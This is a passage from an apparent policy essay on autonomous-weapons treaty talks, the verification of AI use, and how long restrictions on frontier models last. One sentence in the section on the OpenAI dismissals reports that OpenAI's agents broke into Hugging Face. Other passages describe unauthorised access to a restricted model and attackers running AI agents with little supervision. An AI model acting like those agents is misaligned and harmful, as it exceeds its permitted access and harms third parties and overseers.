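The 2024 figures come from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the 2025 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the committee, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support is wide, but many of the states that matter most have withheld it. In the 2023 committee vote, Russia and India were among the five states that voted against, and China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye were among the eight that abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

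The talks that could produce a treaty take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has five protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Since 2024 a group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, has worked on a draft called the rolling text. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

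The convention's review conference in November was supposed to turn this into a mandate to negotiate. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates spent the week in informal session. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority early in the week backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

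At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft text directed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate the instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

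Russia did most of the blocking that night, but the United States also objected. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". That is partly right, because the new mandate is to produce an instrument, while the old one was only to formulate elements of one. But a state that could not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 will still have a veto in 2028.

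Supporters of binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside this convention, as governments frustrated with it did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the states keenest on binding rules are increasingly prepared to do this again if the Geneva talks stay blocked. The resulting treaty would be stronger, but the major powers would not join. The United States, Russia and China never joined either of the earlier treaties, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave the one on mines.

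### The case for a ban

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the operator can't predict, and to limit the rest with rules. A naval gun that shoots only at missiles could still be allowed. Much of the argument is therefore about machines that kill people.

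One worry is that nobody would be held responsible if an autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* points out that the weapon's users probably won't know who or what it will strike. The programmer wrote the code years earlier, with no particular battle in mind. Opponents of a ban reply that a commander who fires artillery into a town is responsible for the result without having seen each victim. This argument holds if the commander has a fair idea of how the weapon will behave. If the weapon may do something that nobody foresaw, the commander can honestly say so, which leaves a gap in accountability.

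The argument from dignity holds that a person should die only if another person has judged it necessary, so it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. An ICRC expert objects that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations." A sceptic can reply that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victim either, and that the dead are no better off for having been chosen by a human being. The disagreement is about whether the wrong lies only in who dies or also in how the decision is made.

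Autonomous weapons could also cause escalation by accident. As a hypothetical example, suppose two hostile countries have a total of 200 autonomous systems facing each other across a border, and each system has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of mistaking something harmless for an attack and firing. They would start about seven accidental exchanges of fire a year. If an officer had to approve each shot and caught 19 out of 20 mistakes, there would be about one accidental exchange every three years. An officer with two seconds to decide would catch far fewer mistakes, so human approval helps only when the officer has enough time to judge. The 2025 resolution also lists a lower threshold for starting conflicts among its concerns, since a government that risks no soldiers may find it easier to attack.

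The same resolution warns that the weapons could spread to armed groups. The parts are cheap, civilian drones are widely available, and targeting software is easy to copy. A treaty would not bind these groups, but it could reduce the number of factories and arsenals from which weapons could be diverted to them. It would do little to stop a group from building its own from a hobby drone and an open-weight model.

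### The case against

Supporters of autonomous weapons think they could kill fewer civilians. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway, whereas a machine doesn't need to protect itself and can hold fire until the target is clear. Guided missiles can already hit a chosen window, but a person chooses the target. An autonomous weapon would have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or recognize that a soldier is trying to surrender. The supporters' argument depends on the weapon doing this at least as well as people do in the same conditions. If testing showed that it could, the case for a ban would be much weaker, though the accountability argument would remain.

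Speed is a better argument for autonomous weapons. Nobody can approve shots one by one against a hundred drones arriving in the same minute. Jamming is another reason for autonomy, because a drone that loses its radio link must either give up or find the target by itself. The proposal from the UN and the ICRC partly addresses these problems, since its ban on targeting people wouldn't cover defences that shoot at drones and missiles. It does less for an army whose attack drones are being jammed, and the rule would put that army at a real military disadvantage.

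A country that gives up autonomous weapons may lose a war to a neighbour that builds them, and Russia's conduct in Geneva gives its neighbours little reason to expect it to comply with a ban. Advocates reply that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions changed behaviour, even among some states outside them, by making the weapons embarrassing to buy and sell. The recent departures from the mine treaty suggest that embarrassment matters less to a country that fears invasion. Armies may also be less willing to give up autonomy than cluster munitions, which most of them could do without.

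Both sides would have less to fear if each could check what the other was doing.

### Why use is harder to check than possession

Treaties that limit possession give inspectors physical objects to check. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant, take samples and watch workers destroy the stockpile, and they can count missile silos in satellite images. A state that cheats has to hide those objects for years.

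A limit on autonomous use is hard to verify because it concerns what happens inside a weapon for a few seconds. A drone may require a pilot's confirmation for each target one day and attack without it the next, after a software update. An inspector who examined the drone before the update would have found nothing wrong. After a strike, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether anyone approved it, and the army that launched it holds the records.

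Some evidence of whether a person controlled an attack would be hard to fake. A drone with no radio receiver can't have had a pilot during its flight. If one operator launches 500 drones and they hit 500 targets within a minute, nobody approved each target individually, because that would have taken about eight decisions a second. States could also agree to keep sealed, time-stamped logs of each attack and show them to investigators if an attack looks suspicious. But the logs would reveal tactics and weaknesses to an enemy, so armies will resist sharing them whether or not they have broken the rules.

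Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by restricting design, for instance by requiring every weapon that can target people to have a working link to an operator. Inspectors could check for the link, but not whether anyone was using it. A ban on possessing the software would be no easier to verify than a ban on using it, because a copy fits on a memory card.

Anthropic's contract had the same weakness. The model it built for national security customers scored the risk of each request, but the company couldn't see the scores. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its two prohibitions and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. The company could do little more than ask, and according to the appeals court, an Anthropic executive did question a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.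 Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. The Pentagon then cited the question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's software would keep working when it was needed.

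## How long restrictions last and what they cost

Withholding a model usually delays other people without stopping them, so the benefit depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in the meantime. In the five cases below, others needed between a week and nearly two years to get the original model or a comparable one.

| Model held back | Restricted from | What others got | When | Gap |
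|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | A copy built at Brown University | August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B, a similar model whose weights Meta gave researchers on request | May 2022 | 23 months |
| LLaMA, a Meta model for approved researchers | 24 February 2023 | The weights themselves, through a leak | 3 March 2023 | 1 week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, a closed rival | 23 April 2026 | 16 days |
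| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with open weights | 4 November 2026 | 5 months |

The cost of rebuilding a model probably explains much of the difference between the GPT-2 and GPT-3 cases. OpenAI had described how it made GPT-2, and students could afford the computing. GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large, and few organisations could pay to train a similar model. The cost of training no longer limits access once a model's weights are public, as happened when someone posted Meta's LLaMA online.

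Anthropic had a short lead with Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, and Axios reported that security tests put it close behind Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. OpenAI can't have built its model in 16 days, so the two companies must already have been close when Anthropic decided to hold back. The gap may have been wider than the dates suggest, since roughly four months of ordinary progress separated the two models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

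OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private and put safeguards on the public version, so the release didn't give attackers what Anthropic had withheld. Anyone who wanted to use such a model without supervision had to wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out about seven months after Mythos Preview and matched Mythos 5 in British government tests.

It is much harder to measure how long an unpublished finding stays secret, because a laboratory that rediscovers a rival's method has little reason to announce it. A case from cryptography suggests that restrictions on some findings last far longer than restrictions on models. By 1974, designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a technique that breaks many ciphers, and they kept it secret at the National Security Agency's request. Academic researchers published it around 1990, and in the meantime other people designed ciphers that it could break.

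### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each major open-weight model came out after the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index of general ability. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with earlier gaps of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, released on 1 December 2026, the gap was 175 days.

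The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. A figure for release day therefore shows the lag at its shortest, and Epoch AI gets a longer lag by averaging over the year.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a longer lag on those with private questions. This is probably because public questions end up in training data, which makes a model look better than it is.

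Open models also seem to trail further at hacking than at other work. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, is about half a year behind. CAISI, the US government's testing office, judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The gap varied by task in an evaluation of an older model, Kimi 2.5, cited by Lawfare. The model was competitive on structured security exercises with closed models released only one or two months earlier, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

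| What was measured | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
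| Hacking, models from most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The five-month lag between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro falls within AISI's range for 2026. If that range holds, then sometime between March and June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that matches one restricted in November 2026, such as Mythos 5.2. This forecast is rough because a single release can change the lag by months.

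Raschka's figures also leave out the models that companies restrict or never release. A company may have reached a given score months before it sold a model that good, in which case its real lead over open-weight developers is longer than its public lead.

### What the time can buy

A well-staffed defender can fix many flaws in two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by 21 April, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two days later.

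Volunteers who maintain open-source software benefit much less from the same delay. A volunteer working alone who needs about two weeks to fix a serious flaw would fix one in 16 days and about ten in five months.

A patch also has to reach users before it can protect them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. A software maker that uses its head start to write patches but takes weeks to deliver them may therefore help attackers in the meantime.

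Some repairs take longer than the lags measured for hacking in 2026. Microsoft and the DNA manufacturers needed ten months to fix the software that screens orders for dangerous sequences. If the design tools that exposed the weakness had been new and closed, and open tools had followed six months later, the fix would have come four months after the open tools.

The software industry appears to have used 2026 well. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported in early November that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. It is unclear how much of this work depended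 on restricted models, because public models also find many flaws.

### How restrictions wear away

A rival may develop the same ability independently, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and the first developer's security cannot prevent that. The other ways of obtaining the ability depend partly on how well the first developer protects its model.

One way to catch up with a leading model is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. This can be cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers from scratch, but it takes a great many answers. Developers can limit accounts and look for customers who collect answers in bulk. A model with 200 vetted customers should be harder to distil than one on public sale, so vetted access may slow imitators as well as criminals. Nobody has shown how much of the open-weight developers' progress comes from distillation, so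 it is hard to say how much longer their lag would be without it.

Theft of the weights is worse for the developer because it is permanent. An outsider might break into the company's computers, or an employee might take a copy. The developer can close a stolen account, but it can't delete the weights from a thief's computer or see what the thief does with them.

Information about a model can leak without the model itself. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, Fortune learned of it from details in a database that anyone could open. Competitors can't run a model using such a leak, but they learn from it what is possible and roughly when to expect it.

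Limiting access to partners may have failed on the first day. Bloomberg reported in April that a handful of people in a private online chat group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, helped by information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had stolen from another company. The members reportedly had not used the model for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later.

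Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But if the report is right, Anthropic failed to detect two weeks of unauthorised use, which a monitored service should have detected.

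David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, was not surprised. He thought thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies that Anthropic had let in. If there were 3,000, and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping that access secure, the chance that all of them would do so is about 5%. Lindner also said that if a chat group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, though governments do have more resources than a chat group.

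### What attackers used in autumn 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's explanation that attackers were using tools, originally written for authorised security testing, that let AI agents carry out an attack with little supervision. They ran these tools on cheap open-weight models or on closed models they had bought access to from illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

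The NCSC thought attackers using AI were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. But AI had made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An AI agent can take just minutes to find a forgotten password or unprotected connection that a human attacker might never have looked for. Current tools are noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier.

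In this account, the attackers did well enough without the best models, which is awkward for the companies that restrict them but doesn't show that the restrictions were useless. A typical criminal broke into poorly secured systems, and the skill at exploitation that made Mythos Preview unusual matters most against well-secured ones. The resale of access does show a weakness in vetting, because a developer that checks its customers learns nothing about the people those customers sell to.

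### What outside researchers lose

Some research is impossible without the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had to retrain filtered models to test whether they relearn biology, and AISI says some of its own work on understanding models also requires the weights. Holding the weights also makes an experiment repeatable, because the developer can't alter or retire the copy on a researcher's computer. A scientist who was halfway through a study of Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 had to wait until July, and the restored service had a new safety classifier that might have caused any difference in the second half of the results.

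Outsiders also miss much of companies' own safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that the company had left most of its safety work unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI had published most of its work on the gravest risks. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled meeting resistance when he wanted to publish on those risks. Researchers at Anthropic said they had considerable freedom to publish, limited mainly by the effort of writing papers.

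The most likely explanation for most of the unpublished work is that busy people don't write everything up. But *On closed-door AI safety research* also identifies commercial motives that would lead a company to keep safety methods to itself. A method that makes a model more reliable helps to sell it. Publishing a problem without a solution invites criticism, and so does publishing a solution that the company finds too expensive to use. Similarly, employees of self-driving car companies told interviewers that their companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

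When companies withhold research, whatever their motive, several laboratories may solve the same problem separately. Outsiders have to guess what the companies are working on, so they may repeat that work or neglect an obvious question because they assume someone at OpenAI has already answered it. A company could avoid much of this by publishing a list of its research topics, which would rarely help an attacker.

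Companies have also disclosed less about the models they sell. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new questions and companies, so the fall overstates any change in behaviour. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

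The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release. Fear of misuse can justify some of this secrecy, since precise details of the data might help someone copy a dangerous model. That fear is a poor reason to hide how many people use a product or what harm they have reported. IBM's score suggests that a business can answer most of the questions, although IBM has less to hide from competitors than a company with one of the strongest models.

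### Companies and countries left outside

Glasswing's members had a head start over attackers. Everyone else had to use public models or wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attackers got on the same day. Lindner expected small companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, because they are least able to keep up.

Open-weight models make up for part of this disadvantage. A bank can run one on its own computers without sending its code to anyone, and the price can be very low, though criminals can get the same prices. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

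Foreign governments and companies have had another reason to prefer open weights since June 2026, when the US government cut off every foreign user of two American models in one evening. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from users who have already downloaded it, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. So American restrictions may push some defenders abroad towards Chinese models. That would reduce the harm to those defenders from being left out, but it would also reduce American companies' ability to notice misuse or repair safeguards.

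The companies that hold the strongest models gain power by restricting them, even when their real motive is caution. They learn about new dangers before anyone else, decide who may prepare for them, and can use the models in their own research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute complains that small, privileged groups have often taken risks on behalf of millions of people who had no say. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this, because a small group makes that decision too, and others can't reverse it. Outside scrutiny would help in both cases, but it requires that employees can speak to outsiders.

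### The dismissals at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

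OpenAI said three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that an investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. After the researchers complained publicly, the company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

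The researchers give a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure people can still monitor AI systems, and the three say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

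In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They argued that if behaviour that was normal a month earlier could now end a career, nobody at the company could tell what was allowed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denies.

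OpenAI needs confidentiality rules. An investigation of a break-in involves security details and unreleased models, and inviting in an evaluator doesn't give every employee permission to send that evaluator anything. It also counts in OpenAI's favour that METR was able to publish. But the company's public statements that October did not specify what information the three researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether they broke a sensible rule or whether managers enforced a vague one against people who had become inconvenient.

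Some of the damage to outside scrutiny occurs no matter who is right. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will say less, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. OpenAI could reduce employees' fear of saying too much, without disclosing secrets, by publishing its rules for such investigations, including what staff may share and who can approve an exception. Conjecture's policy was slow and cautious, but its staff knew who was allowed to hear what.

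### Whether the delay is worth the cost

Supporters of restriction can argue that a short delay is enough if defenders use it, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the restriction ends. The 271 patches in Firefox still protect people now that anyone can download a model of similar ability. Critics can reply that Mozilla employs security engineers and was invited to use the restricted model. Maintainers with neither advantage did not benefit from the delay unless someone else scanned their code and sent them a report.

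Giving every defender the tools at once, as critics would prefer, works only if defenders act before attackers do, and the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox before Firefox users had received the fixes, and the NCSC found criminals exploiting weaknesses that organisations should have fixed long before. Attackers need to find only one neglected machine, so a tool that reaches both sides on the same day tends to favour attackers at first.

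But neglect also weakens the argument for delay. An organisation that has ignored a known weakness for years won't necessarily fix it because Anthropic waits another five months. Two days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A longer delay would have let them fix more, but so would paying more people to write patches, and that wouldn't have kept the model from anyone.
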